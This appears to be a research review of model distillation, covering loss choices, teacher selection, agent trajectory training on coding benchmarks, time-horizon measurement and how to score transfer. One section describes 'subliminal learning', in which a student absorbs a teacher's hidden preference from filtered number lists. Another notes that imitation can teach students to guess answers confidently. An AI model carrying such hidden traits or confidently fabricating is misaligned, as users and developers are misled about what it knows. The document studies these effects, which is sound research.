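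Another way to test whether distillation teaches new abilities is to let a model attempt each problem many times. If distillation only brings out latent ability, the original model should eventually solve the same problems by luck. *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reviews mixed evidence. Some studies found that, given enough attempts, a model solves at least as many problems before distillation as after it. But Alibaba found that on-policy distillation increased the number of mathematics problems its Qwen3 model could solve at least once in 64 attempts, while reinforcement learning from the same starting point did not.

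Tang and Yang then ran a more controlled test. Nobody can list everything a model has learned from the web, so they invented facts it could not already have learned. Each fact was a table that gave a random digit for every pair of digits, and each question required the model to apply a table to two four-digit numbers, one position at a time. Because the entries were random, the model could only memorise them.

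The skill they tested was combining results in the right order. They first trained each student on 20 tables and on chains of operations such as

$$((a \circ_1 b) \circ_2 c) \circ_3 d$$

where each numbered circle refers to a table and each step uses the result of the one before. The students handled these well but almost always failed on trees such as

$$(a \circ_1 b) \circ_3 (c \circ_2 d)$$

where the model must work out the second bracket before it can use the result of the first. The researchers then trained a copy of each student on trees, with no new tables, and used that copy as the teacher in on-policy distillation.

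Across four models with 0.6 billion to 7 billion parameters, the students solved an average of 79% of problems with tree shapes that neither they nor their teacher had seen in training. Students whose teacher had learned nothing extra solved under 1%. The first group had therefore learned a general procedure, since copying particular solutions would not have helped with new shapes.

This is the best evidence so far that imitation can teach more than a style or a habit, but it doesn't fully rule out that the students already had a latent ability. The pre-training data surely included nested brackets. When students without the skill failed, they tended to work through a tree from left to right as if it were a chain, as their preparation had taught them to. Distillation may partly have restored an ability that this preparation had suppressed. In either case, the student already had every fact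 it needed.

### Factual recall

Facts, by contrast, transferred poorly. Tang and Yang trained another teacher on five extra tables and repeated the procedure. The students correctly answered only 13% of single questions about those tables and 0.5% of chains that used the tables at every step. Allowing 32 attempts at each single question raised the 13% only to 16%.

The cause was the loss function. Reverse KL divergence, the standard choice for on-policy distillation, weights each token by the probability that the student gives it. Suppose the teacher gives the right digit a probability of 99% and the student gives it 0.1%. That digit then contributes less than 0.01 to the reverse KL loss, so training discourages the student's wrong digits without clearly indicating the right one. Forward KL divergence weights each token by the teacher's probability, so the same digit contributes about 6.8.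 Switching to forward KL raised one student's accuracy on the new tables from 11% to 54%, and another's from 33% to 94%.

Ordinary fine-tuning on a teacher's text pushes the student in the same direction as forward KL, so a developer using a closed API can transfer facts this way, but each fact has to appear in the data. Learning one table doesn't help the student with the next, whereas a method for evaluating brackets works for every problem with brackets. A developer can teach a method with a modest set of examples, but would have to ask the teacher about most minor historical figures to transfer its knowledge of them.

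A test with real questions showed a similar but weaker contrast. A teacher trained on 809 questions about recent events learned to answer 85% of them. After on-policy distillation with reverse KL on those questions, the student's score went from 11.3% to 9.6%. With a mathematics teacher, the student's score on new competition problems rose from 17.4% to 23.9%, a gain of 13 problems out of 201. The teacher scored 43.8%.

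Commercial models seem to have the same weakness. Epoch AI observes that OpenAI's "mini" models, which it describes as distilled from larger ones, often do worse on tasks that require recalling a lot of knowledge. A small model has less room to store facts, but this can be hard to notice in casual use. For example, human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time.

Imitation can even make a student less honest about what it doesn't know. If a teacher knows the date of an obscure treaty and the student does not, the training example still shows the student a confident date. Gudibande and colleagues repeat other researchers' warning that enough such examples teach a model to guess. The student learns to answer questions about treaties with precise dates, whether or not it knows them.

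### When a stronger teacher makes a worse student

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) at Apple studied how the choice of teacher affects a student in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, for which they trained many pairs of teachers and students of different sizes. They measured each model's loss on ordinary text, where a lower loss means that the model predicts the text better. Their law has this general form:

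$$L_S = L_T + g(N_S, D_S, L_T)$$

L_S is the student's loss, L_T is the teacher's, N_S is the number of parameters in the student, and D_S is the amount of text it trains on. The function g is the gap between the two losses, which shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more text. The teacher's size and training don't appear in the formula because they affect the student only through the teacher's loss.

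The gap also tends to widen as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder for a limited student to match. As an invented example, suppose a better teacher lowers L_T from 2.3 to 2.2 but raises the gap from 0.30 to 0.45. The student's loss then rises from 2.60 to 2.65, so the weaker teacher would have produced a better student. This happens when the teacher's ability exceeds what the student has the capacity to learn. A larger student, or one trained on more text, can benefit from a stronger teacher.

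The law also describes when distillation is a better use of compute than ordinary pre-training. If the teacher already exists or will serve many students, distillation works better up to a certain amount of compute, which grows with the size of the student. Beyond that amount, ordinary pre-training does at least as well. If a developer would have to train a teacher for a single student, it is usually better to use the compute to train the student directly.

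These results come from pre-training with the teacher's full probabilities, so the formula can't reliably predict what 100,000 chains of thought from a closed API will do for a coding model. It does suggest that the R1 students' shortfall has more than one remedy, since a small student may benefit more from an easier teacher than from extra examples from its current one.

### Text too far from the student's own

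A student can gain the ability its developer wanted but lose others that nobody checked. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) criticises researchers for assuming that a student that matches its teacher's score on a main test has also kept the teacher's other important abilities. The student may even lose abilities it had before the training, as the 2023 students did when training on ChatGPT conversations lowered their scores on factual questions.

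*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, July 2026) traces one cause of such losses. The researchers wanted to give a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model a new trait, such as concern for animal welfare. They started with answers written by GPT-4.1 and made two training sets from them. GPT-4.1 rewrote the answers for one set and the Qwen model rewrote them for the other, both times to bring out the reasons behind the trait. Training on GPT-4.1's rewrites gave the Qwen model a stronger trait than training on its own rewrites, but also lowered its GPQA score more.

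The damage did not depend on how capable the rewriting model was. Rewrites by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 also lowered the GPQA score, while rewrites by a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model did about as little harm as the student's own. The researchers infer that the damage depends on how closely the text resembles what the student would have written. Models from the same family tend to write similarly.

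A larger Qwen model scored lower on GPQA after learning an outlook on life from text written by Claude. Mixing in ordinary instructions that the model had answered itself recovered most of the loss and kept the new outlook. Claude Sonnet's answers to the same instructions did not help. Adding the model's own answers after training, instead of during it, restored the score but weakened the outlook.

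Training a model on text from another model family can lower its GPQA score. This is a problem for a company copying a rival, because the rival's model usually comes from another family and writes differently. But the score doesn't always fall. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student scored 7 points higher on GPQA than the version trained by reinforcement learning. The student's training text was full of correct technical reasoning, which probably outweighed any harm from the unfamiliar style. Training on text about animal welfare doesn't bring that benefit on a science test.

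### Traits that nobody meant to transfer

Some side effects of imitation are easy to see in the data. The 2023 students became less toxic as they copied ChatGPT's way of declining offensive requests. A student can also pick up a trait that isn't visible in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a teacher model that it loved a particular animal and then had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student then named the teacher's animal as its favourite much more often than before.

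The effect generally required the teacher and the student to share a base model. The researchers gave a mathematical reason for this. If both models start from the same weights and the teacher has moved only slightly from them, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the outputs are about. This argument does not apply when the starting weights differ.

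Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect is also fragile. LoRA fine-tunes a model by freezing its weights and training a small set of extra ones, whose number depends on a setting called the rank. In a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a love of cats transferred best at rank 8 and a love of eagles at rank 64, while a love of dolphins didn't transfer at any rank. The effect disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's weights.

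The transfer also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction placed before a conversation. One student trained on numbers from a teacher that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the system prompt was the same as in training. Without that prompt, it mentioned them in 13%, close to the 9% before training.

"Artifact" may be too strong a word for the effect in general. The original study found it most reliably in OpenAI's models, and Nief and colleagues could not examine those because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Still, hidden preferences of this kind probably pose little risk to a company that trains its own base model on a rival's outputs. The risk is greater when a developer uses one version of a model to write training data for another version built on the same base.

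The amount of data may also matter. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) compares how strongly a trait appears in two students that differ only in whether their teacher had it. As the title indicates, this difference can grow with the number of examples. A developer that finds no unwanted trait after a small trial run should therefore test again after the full run.

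## How an imitated skill becomes the ability to finish a job alone

Finishing a job alone takes more than giving good single answers. Suppose a user reports that a program crashes on dates before 1970. The model has to find the right file, reproduce the crash, change the code and run the tests. If the change breaks something else, the model has to detect the problem and undo the change. It also has to determine when the work is finished.

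### What a trajectory can teach

Developers teach these skills by training the student on a stronger agent's trajectories. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Distilling LLM Agent into Small Models with Retrieval and Code Tools*, divide each trajectory into repeated cycles of thought, action and observation. For the date bug, the thought might be that some function must convert dates to numbers. The action is then a command that searches for this function, and the observation is the list of files that the search returns. The loss is the same as in other fine-tuning on a teacher's text, except that it counts only the thoughts and actions:

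$$L_{\text{agent}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log q(r_t, a_t \mid x, \tau_{<t})$$

Here x is the task, r_t and a_t are the teacher's thought and action at step t, and τ_{<t} is everything that happened before that step. The student takes the observations as input but doesn't learn to predict them, because the tools will supply them when the student is in use.

The rest of the agent is ordinary software, which developers call a scaffold. It runs the model in a loop, carries out the model's commands and returns the results. The table shows how the model and the scaffold divide the work in a typical coding agent.

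| What the job needs | What the trajectory shows | What the scaffold supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The teacher's reasons for each next step | A short general plan in the instructions |
| Tool use | Commands in the right format | The tools themselves |
| Noticing errors | How the teacher responds to a failed test | The test results and error messages |
| Recovery | How the teacher corrects its own mistakes | Sometimes a filter for commands that don't run |
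| Stopping | When the teacher submits its work | A limit on steps and cost |

A student picks up the habits that its examples contain. In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained one small student on trajectories in which the teacher worked from an ordinary bug report, and another on trajectories in which the teacher received a failing test instead and so had no need to reproduce the bug. On 500 new bugs, the first student tried to reproduce the problem 379 times and the second 127 times. The habit made little difference to these weak models, which fixed 7.7% and 7.3% of the bugs respectively.

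A scaffold can make up for some of what the student lacks. Kang and colleagues' scaffold requested eight candidate actions at each step, discarded those that failed to run, and chose the one whose result was most common. This raised a 3-billion-parameter student's average score from 34.4% to 36.6%. But a scaffold helps less when the student's commands run but are poorly chosen. Yang and colleagues' best student often got stuck viewing one part of a file after another. Simple changes to the scaffold reduced this repetition but didn't seem to increase the number of bugs the student fixed.

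### How small gains multiply

Suppose each step of a job succeeds with probability p, the steps are independent, and one failure ruins the job. A job of n steps then succeeds with probability pⁿ, and the longest job that a model completes at success rate s has this many steps:

$$n = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At a per-step success rate of p = 0.95, the model completes about half of 13-step jobs. If imitation raises p to 0.99, it completes half of 69-step jobs, which are about five times as long. The same gain of four percentage points helps a weaker model much less, since raising p from 0.80 to 0.84 extends the job length it can complete half the time only from three steps to four. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 extends that length from 69 steps to 693.

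*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relationship to argue that single-step tests understate progress, because the length of job a model can finish may keep growing exponentially even as its scores on those tests rise more and more slowly. A student model that nearly matches its teacher on single answers may therefore still fail to finish jobs that the teacher can.

The formula pⁿ fits some data well. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) compared several curves for how success declines as tasks get longer, and the geometric curve, pⁿ, fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success followed a threshold or cliff curve, with strong models staying nearly perfect up to some length and then failing. A developer who tested such a model only on short jobs would not see these failures.

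### Why steps are not independent

The formula assumes that no mistake can be repaired, but a good agent repairs many of its own. If a model makes a mistake on 5% of steps but detects and fixes four in five of those mistakes, only 1% of steps do lasting damage. Apart from the extra steps spent on repairs, it can handle jobs as long as a model that makes mistakes on 1% of steps and fixes none. Recovery therefore matters as much as accuracy, but a student trained on solutions without mistakes may have no examples of recovery to learn from.

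The philosopher Toby Ord analysed data from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he suggested that agents have a roughly constant chance of failing for each minute a task would take a human, so doubling the length of a task would square the probability of success. He took this as a sign that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

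Ord has since changed his mind. As *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) recounts, later analyses used a more flexible curve:

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^{\kappa}\}$$

S(t) is the probability of success on a task of length t, s now sets the time scale, and κ determines the shape. A κ of 1 means a constant risk of failure, and a lower κ means the risk appears to fall as the task goes on. One analysis estimated κ at 0.6 to 0.9 for leading models and about 0.37 for people. Ord concluded that agents probably don't have a half-life after all.

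*Within-task hazards of AI agents* objects that these curves cannot show whether the risk of failure at each step falls during a task, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose a model has a step success rate of 0.99 on half of its tasks and 0.91 on the other half. It would complete about 25% of 69-step tasks, while a model with a rate of 0.95 on every task would complete 3%. The risk seems to fall with length, even though it is constant within each task, because nearly all the long tasks that succeed are easy ones. Researchers can separate the two explanations by running the same task many times.

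### When the student leaves the teacher's path

A mistake can also make the next one more likely. If a student edits the wrong file, it may then get error messages that appear in none of its teacher's examples.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give a bound on the damage:

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

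The student's expected total cost, J(π), is at most J(π*) + T²ε, where J(π*) is the expert's expected total cost, T is the number of steps in the job, and ε is the student's error rate in situations that the expert reaches. Each step costs between 0 and 1. The bound contains T² because the student has T chances to make a first mistake, and each could add up to T to the total cost. With an error rate of 1%, the extra cost is at most 4 for a 20-step job and 16 for a 40-step job. This is a worst case, but Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the extra cost does grow with the square of the number of steps.

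Their remedy is an algorithm called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The student acts, the expert supplies the right action for each situation that the student gets into, and the student trains on all the examples collected so far. On-policy distillation uses the same idea of teaching the student on its own attempts. With enough rounds, the bound becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

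where ε_N is the lowest error rate that any one version of the student could achieve on the situations collected over N rounds, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over afterwards. When an expert can recover from any mistake within a few steps, u is small and the extra cost grows only in proportion to T. But if one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, u can be as large as T, and the penalty is quadratic again.

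Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reply that plain imitation may not deserve its bad reputation. They analyse the loss that developers already use for fine-tuning on text, and obtain a bound of this form:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \frac{R \log|\Pi|}{n}$$

J now stands for reward instead of cost, R is the largest total reward a job can give, |Π| is the number of different policies the student could learn, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the job doesn't appear in the formula. If a bug fix earns 1 for passing the tests and 0 otherwise, R is 1 whether the job takes ten steps or a hundred. If every step earns its own reward, R grows with the length of the job, but the penalty then grows linearly rather than quadratically.

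The two results are compatible because they hold different things fixed. Ross and colleagues fix the error rate per step and make the job longer, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of complete demonstrations, so a longer job gives the imitator more steps to learn from. Foster and colleagues prove a limit on the imitator's departures from the expert over the whole job. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitator did no worse on longer jobs.

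Their bound requires that the same model acts at every step, that the expert always makes the same choice in the same situation, and that the student can represent the expert exactly. A language-model agent meets the first condition. It usually fails the second because language models choose their words partly at random, and Foster and colleagues show that a quadratic penalty can then return if every step earns a reward. The third condition is doubtful whenever a small student copies a much larger teacher.

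*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) provides some direct evidence of drift in coding agents. It reports how far a 4-billion-parameter student's choices diverged from its teacher's in situations that the student itself had reached. With plain imitation, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 and then rose to 0.126 as training continued. It stayed near 0.10 with the paper's version of DAgger, in which the teacher and student take turns within a job and the teacher acts less often as training goes on.

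### Experiments with stronger agents' trajectories

Rival developers reportedly want this kind of data. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of collecting Claude's outputs through fraudulent accounts. According to Interconnects, Anthropic listed agentic coding and tool use among the targets of two of them, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Published experiments show more clearly what such data can do, because they include scores from before the training.

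Kang and colleagues used one of the smallest training sets. Their teacher, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, answered 3,000 questions using a search tool and a code interpreter. They discarded the wrong answers and trained four smaller Qwen models on the rest. Across eight tests of factual and mathematical questions, the smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved from an average of 1.8% to 19.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 36.5% to 39.9%, compared with the teacher's 46.0%.

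The smallest student's gain is less dramatic than it looks. Before training, it scored 11.0% without tools but only 1.8% with them, because it rarely wrote a command that worked. Much of its improvement came from learning to use the tools at all. The jobs were also short, with a limit of five steps.

Yang and colleagues inserted bugs into 128 real Python projects and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet try to fix them, which it did in 36% of 17,906 attempts. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on records of 5,016 successful attempts and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug reports from 12 other projects. The Qwen model's score rose from 6.8% to 40.2%, compared with 58.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

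The student model had learned to judge when it was finished. Of the runs it ended itself, 60% were correct, compared with 63% for Claude. But it was much worse than Claude at getting unstuck. More than a quarter of its runs contained a sequence of at least ten repeated actions, compared with under 4% of Claude's, and 89% of runs with such a sequence failed. In just over half of its failures, the student hit a limit on steps or cost, often before it had changed any code.

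Later students have scored higher, but their gains vary widely. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) trained a student on a large collection of tasks from real projects, with no artificial bugs inserted. *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) started with a small model that was already good at the work. The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified before and after training.

| Source | Student | Training | Before | After |
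|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Coder, 32 billion | 5,016 successful trajectories | 6.8% | 40.2% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Successful trajectories from 2,338 tasks | 11.2% | 22.9% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3, 4 billion | Teacher and student taking turns, same tasks | 11.2% | 27.3% |
| *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* | Qwen3, 30 billion | Trajectories from real-project tasks | 22.0% | 64.0% |
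| He and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Unfiltered teacher trajectories, 5,000 tasks | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| He and colleagues | Qwen3.5, 9 billion | Teacher scoring the student's own runs, same tasks | 57.9% | 60.5–61.7% |

Li and colleagues' results show how much of an early gain can come from finishing more attempts. Before training, their 4-billion-parameter student submitted a fix for only 52% of the bugs. After plain imitation, it submitted one for 98%, and its success rate doubled. But the share of submitted fixes that were correct barely changed, from about 21% to 23%. This comparison may slightly understate the model's improvement, since the bugs it newly attempted may have been harder. Taking turns with the teacher raised the share to 28%, so that method seems to have improved the fixes themselves.

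Plain imitation made the student model in He and colleagues' study worse. The student could already finish jobs, so it had less to gain, and the researchers deliberately kept the teacher's failed trajectories in the training set. They expect that removing those failures would recover part of the loss. The student improved when the teacher instead scored the student's own runs, including the failed ones. It also improved when it produced all of its runs before training and the teacher scored them in advance, which cut computing time by 59–73%.

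The training loss can be misleading. In one study that used two loss functions, a student from another model family fell into severe repetition with one of them while its loss kept decreasing. A developer therefore has to test the student on whole jobs to find out whether the training has worked.

*SWE-Prime* (2026) argues that even a successful trajectory can be a bad example, because passing the tests doesn't make every step worth copying. A teacher may open 30 irrelevant files before it finds the bug. How a developer builds the trajectories can matter more than which model writes them. In *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026), the model that wrote the trajectories had access to privileged information about the task, and replacing it with a weaker one changed the students' gains by no more than 0.2 percentage points. More trajectories generally help, and *SWE-Dev* (2025) found that larger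 students gained more from them.

Reinforcement learning can further improve a model that has first learned by imitation. When Li and colleagues tried reinforcement learning alone on their 4-billion-parameter student, using an easier set of 293 tasks, the score rose only from 11.2% to 11.6%, probably because the model so rarely succeeded. *SWE-TRACE* (2026) reports 38.9% for a model of the same size trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning. The scaffolds and data also differed, so the order of training may not explain the whole difference.

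Epoch AI rated SWE-bench Verified as flawed in September 2026. In February of that year, OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that frontier models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. A student's gain is still informative because the student faces the same faulty tests before and after training, but comparisons between model families or years are less reliable. He et al. also found the same pattern on the newer SWE-bench Pro, where their student's score fell from 35.9% to 34.5% with plain imitation but rose to as much as 39.4% when the teacher scored its runs.

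### Why the autonomy stays narrow

Most of these experiments concern bug fixing because a computer can check the result by running tests. Developers use the tests to separate good trajectories from bad ones and to set the reward in reinforcement learning, and the agent can run them during a job to check whether its fix has worked. If an agent fixes a bug half the time and the tests reliably catch its failures, three independent attempts will produce a working fix 87.5% of the time. No comparable test exists for a legal memo or a marketing plan, so a developer has to pay people to judge the examples or use another model to rate them.

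A student model also gains autonomy faster when it keeps working in the same setting. Yang and colleagues further trained their 32-billion-parameter student on 700 trajectories from SymPy, a mathematics library. Its score on newer SymPy bugs rose from 33.3% to 42.4%, with only a slight loss elsewhere. The test had only 22 bugs, so the gain is about two bugs. A company that wants an agent for its own software could train one on its code in the same way. Broad ability is harder to build. When Yang and colleagues spread 700 trajectories over more projects, general performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of projects, so each doubling of that number added about the same gain.

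A student can still learn to do kinds of jobs that were not in its training set. Kang and colleagues trained students on factual questions that require combining two pieces of information, then tested them on questions that require three. The 3-billion-parameter student improved from 8.8% to 13.0%, about half the teacher's 25.2%. But the new questions involved the same tools and encyclopedia. Agents have had more trouble in less familiar conditions. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that they struggled where feedback was unclear or where they had to seek out information they hadn't been given.

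Mistakes are also easier to reverse in some jobs than in others. A coding agent can undo a bad edit, which keeps Ross and colleagues' u small, where u is a limit on the loss one mistake can add if the expert takes over afterwards. An agent that pays invoices cannot easily take back a payment, so the same error rate does more damage.

One weak skill can limit a whole job. Suppose a job has 20 steps that a student completes 99% of the time and one that it completes 30% of the time, such as getting a missing detail from a customer. The student finishes about 25% of these jobs. Perfecting the other 20 steps would raise that only to 30%. The student needs examples of the step it is bad at, and more trajectories of the kind the developer already has won't provide them.

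### How long a job models can finish

METR measures time horizons by giving agents tasks that people have also done. It fits a curve relating the agents' success rate to how long the tasks take people, then finds the task length at which predicted success is 50% or 80%. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, METR estimated the 50% horizon at 3.6 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 5.3 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. A correction in March lowered recent models' figures by up to 20%. METR estimates a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. It warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so estimates of 20 hours for one model and 30 for another would not reliably show which is more capable.

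Horizons are much shorter at higher success rates. METR's 2025 paper found that models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons. *BRIDGE* (2026), which uses models' performance on tasks to estimate how long those tasks take people, estimates that frontier models have a horizon of about two hours at 50% success and 40 minutes at 80%. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, the 50% horizon would be 3.1 times the 80% horizon, close to BRIDGE's ratio of about 3. METR's larger ratio fits the curves with κ between 0.6 and 0.9, which imply a ratio of 3.5 to 6.6.

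Neither figure describes a job that an agent can safely do when nobody can check the result. METR's 2025 paper had too few tasks to measure horizons confidently at success rates such as 95%. If the risk of failure were constant throughout a task, a model with a two-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of less than two minutes at 99%.

*Think Fast* (2026) reports far shorter horizons for open-weight models, but it measured them without chain of thought. The best, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, had a 50% horizon of 1.1 minutes, and the worst, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, managed about three seconds. Comparing these figures with METR's would not show how far open-weight models trail the frontier, because METR's agents can reason at length and use tools. The newer Kimi K2.6 had a horizon of only 0.51 minutes, although it generally beats K2.5 on other benchmarks. *Think Fast*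 suggests that its prompts may have been poorly suited to some models.

A measured horizon also depends on the choice of tasks and the curve fitted to the results. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) calculated horizons for mathematical programming puzzles and treats them as summaries of one benchmark, not as constants of a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) refitted METR's data with more flexible curves. For six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the estimates changed substantially, some by more than METR's stated margin of error, because tasks that took people anywhere from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally hard for the models. Small students are likely to have horizons in this range, so a modest improvement could look like a large jump or not show up at all.

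## Measuring transfer stage by stage

A student's score after training means little by itself. To find out how much of a teacher's ability the student has gained, a developer also needs the student's score before training and the teacher's score on the same test. The gap recovered combines the three:

$$G = \frac{S_1 - S_0}{T - S_0}$$

S₀ is the student's score before training, S₁ is its score afterwards, and T is the teacher's score. If a student goes from 20% to 50% and its teacher scores 80%, the student has recovered 30 points of a 60-point gap, or half. A fraction of 0 means no gain, 1 means the student matches its teacher, and a negative fraction means training made the student worse.

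The ratio makes some earlier results easier to compare. The 32-billion-parameter coding student that learned from Claude 3.7 Sonnet recovered 65% of the gap on SWE-bench Verified. On the factual questions that Gudibande and colleagues used, the 13-billion-parameter student recovered 64% of the gap to ChatGPT after training on similar questions, and −45% after training on general conversations. A 7-billion-parameter student gained almost as many points from the same narrow data (5 compared with 7), but recovered only 36% of the gap because it had started further behind.

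### Where the ratio comes from

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the ratio at OpenAI under the name "performance gap recovered". They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a weak model as a stand-in for the human supervisor. They fine-tuned the weak model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much stronger model on those labels. They then trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to find its ceiling:

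$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{weak-to-strong} - \text{weak}}{\text{strong ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

When GPT-4 learned from a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half the gap on language tasks. With an extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions, it recovered nearly 80%.

The supervisor here is the weaker model, which changes what the ratio means. The research group EleutherAI points out that a strong student that imitates its weak supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, scores 0. In distillation from a stronger teacher, perfect imitation scores 1. The ceiling in the original experiment is what the strong model can do when properly trained, and Burns and colleagues argue that the supervisor only has to elicit what that model already knows. In distillation the ceiling is another model's score, so a gain can combine ability the student already had with ability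 it learned from the teacher, and the formula cannot separate the two.

### The choice of scale

The same student can recover very different shares of a gap depending on the units. Suppose its time horizon rises from 15 minutes to 1 hour, and its teacher's is 16 hours. In minutes, it has gained 45 out of a possible 945, or 5%. In doublings, it has gained two out of a possible six, or 33%. The formula for doublings is

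$$G_{\log} = \frac{\log(h_1/h_0)}{\log(h_T/h_0)}$$

where h₀ and h₁ are the student's horizons before and after training, and h_T is the teacher's.

Measuring transfer in minutes helps answer questions about the work itself, such as how much of the teacher's longest job the student could take on. For questions about development, doublings are more useful because frontier time horizons have tended to double at regular intervals. If a doubling takes four months, the student's gain of two doublings equals eight months of frontier progress, and the four doublings that remain put it sixteen months behind.

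Success rates raise the same problem. Suppose a student's accuracy on single steps rises from 90% to 99%, and its teacher's is 99.9%. For a company that pays someone to correct each failed step, failures fall from 100 per thousand steps to 10, compared with 1 for the teacher, so the student provides 91% of the saving the teacher would. But if one failed step ruins a job, the longest job the student can complete half the time grows from about 7 steps to 69, compared with the teacher's 693. The student has then closed 9% of the gap in steps, or about half of it on a logarithmic scale. A developer should therefore choose the scale before seeing the results, or it will be tempted to report whichever figure looks best.

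### Ceilings, noise and the choice of teacher

A test that is too easy makes transfer look more complete than it is. If a student improves from 70% to 95% and the teacher scores 98%, the student has recovered 89% of the gap on that test, but the teacher may be able to solve far harder problems that aren't on it. The time-horizon example has the same weakness. METR's tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a teacher measured at 16 hours might have a true horizon of 64 hours. The student would then have recovered a quarter of the gap, measured in doublings, instead of a third.

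The ratio is unusable when the gap is zero or negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) leaves some cells of its results table blank because the weak model outscored the strong model's ceiling. A narrow gap is almost as bad, because small errors in the scores become large errors in the ratio. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) compares a 500-question mathematics test with a version about ten times as long. On the short test, the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%. On the long test, the weak model scored 9.3% and the ceiling was 20.1%. The paper considers the short test precise enough, but the gap, which is the denominator of its ratio, was about 30% wider on the long test.

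The likely error is easy to estimate. If the three scores have independent standard errors σ₀, σ₁ and σ_T, then the standard error of the gap recovered is approximately

$$\text{SE}(G) \approx \frac{\sqrt{\sigma_1^2 + (1-G)^2\sigma_0^2 + G^2\sigma_T^2}}{T - S_0}$$

On a 200-question test, a student that improves from 20% to 50% when its teacher scores 80% has recovered 50% of the gap, give or take about 13 percentage points at 95% confidence. A student that improves from 50% to 55% when its teacher scores 60% has also recovered 50%, but the margin is about 84 points, so the result is too imprecise to be useful. Comparing the models question by question usually narrows these margins.

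An unchanged model can seem to improve from one run to the next. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) ran the same untrained student three times on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, and the student scored 46.7%, 40.0% and 40.0%. If the teacher scored 60%, and a developer used the second run as the score before training and the first as the score after, a student that had learned nothing would seem to have recovered a third of the gap.

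The choice of teacher also changes the ratio. In *What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on trajectories from four teachers and tested the copies on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 69.4% and its student 15.5%. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored only 39.3%, but its student scored 20.6%. Before this training, the Qwen model scored about 3.5%, judging by the paper's statement that its best result, 24.3%, was a sevenfold improvement.

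By these figures, Claude's student recovered 18% of the gap to its teacher and DeepSeek's student recovered 48%. Much of that difference arises because DeepSeek's student started with a smaller gap to close. Measured against Claude, DeepSeek's student recovered 26%. A developer comparing training methods should therefore use one reference model throughout and always report the raw scores alongside the ratio.

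### One test for each stage

Each of the five stages of transfer needs its own test, and the table gives one possible procedure. No field-wide standard exists, so the developer has to set the exact thresholds, preferably before training begins.

| Stage | Test | Result that shows the student has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Judges guess which of two answers the teacher wrote | They do little better than chance |
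| Familiar tasks | Held-out tasks from the same source as the training prompts | The student beats an equally trained control and recovers most of the gap |
| Unseen tasks | New tasks in the same domain, written after data collection | The student beats the control and recovers nearly as much of the gap as on familiar tasks |
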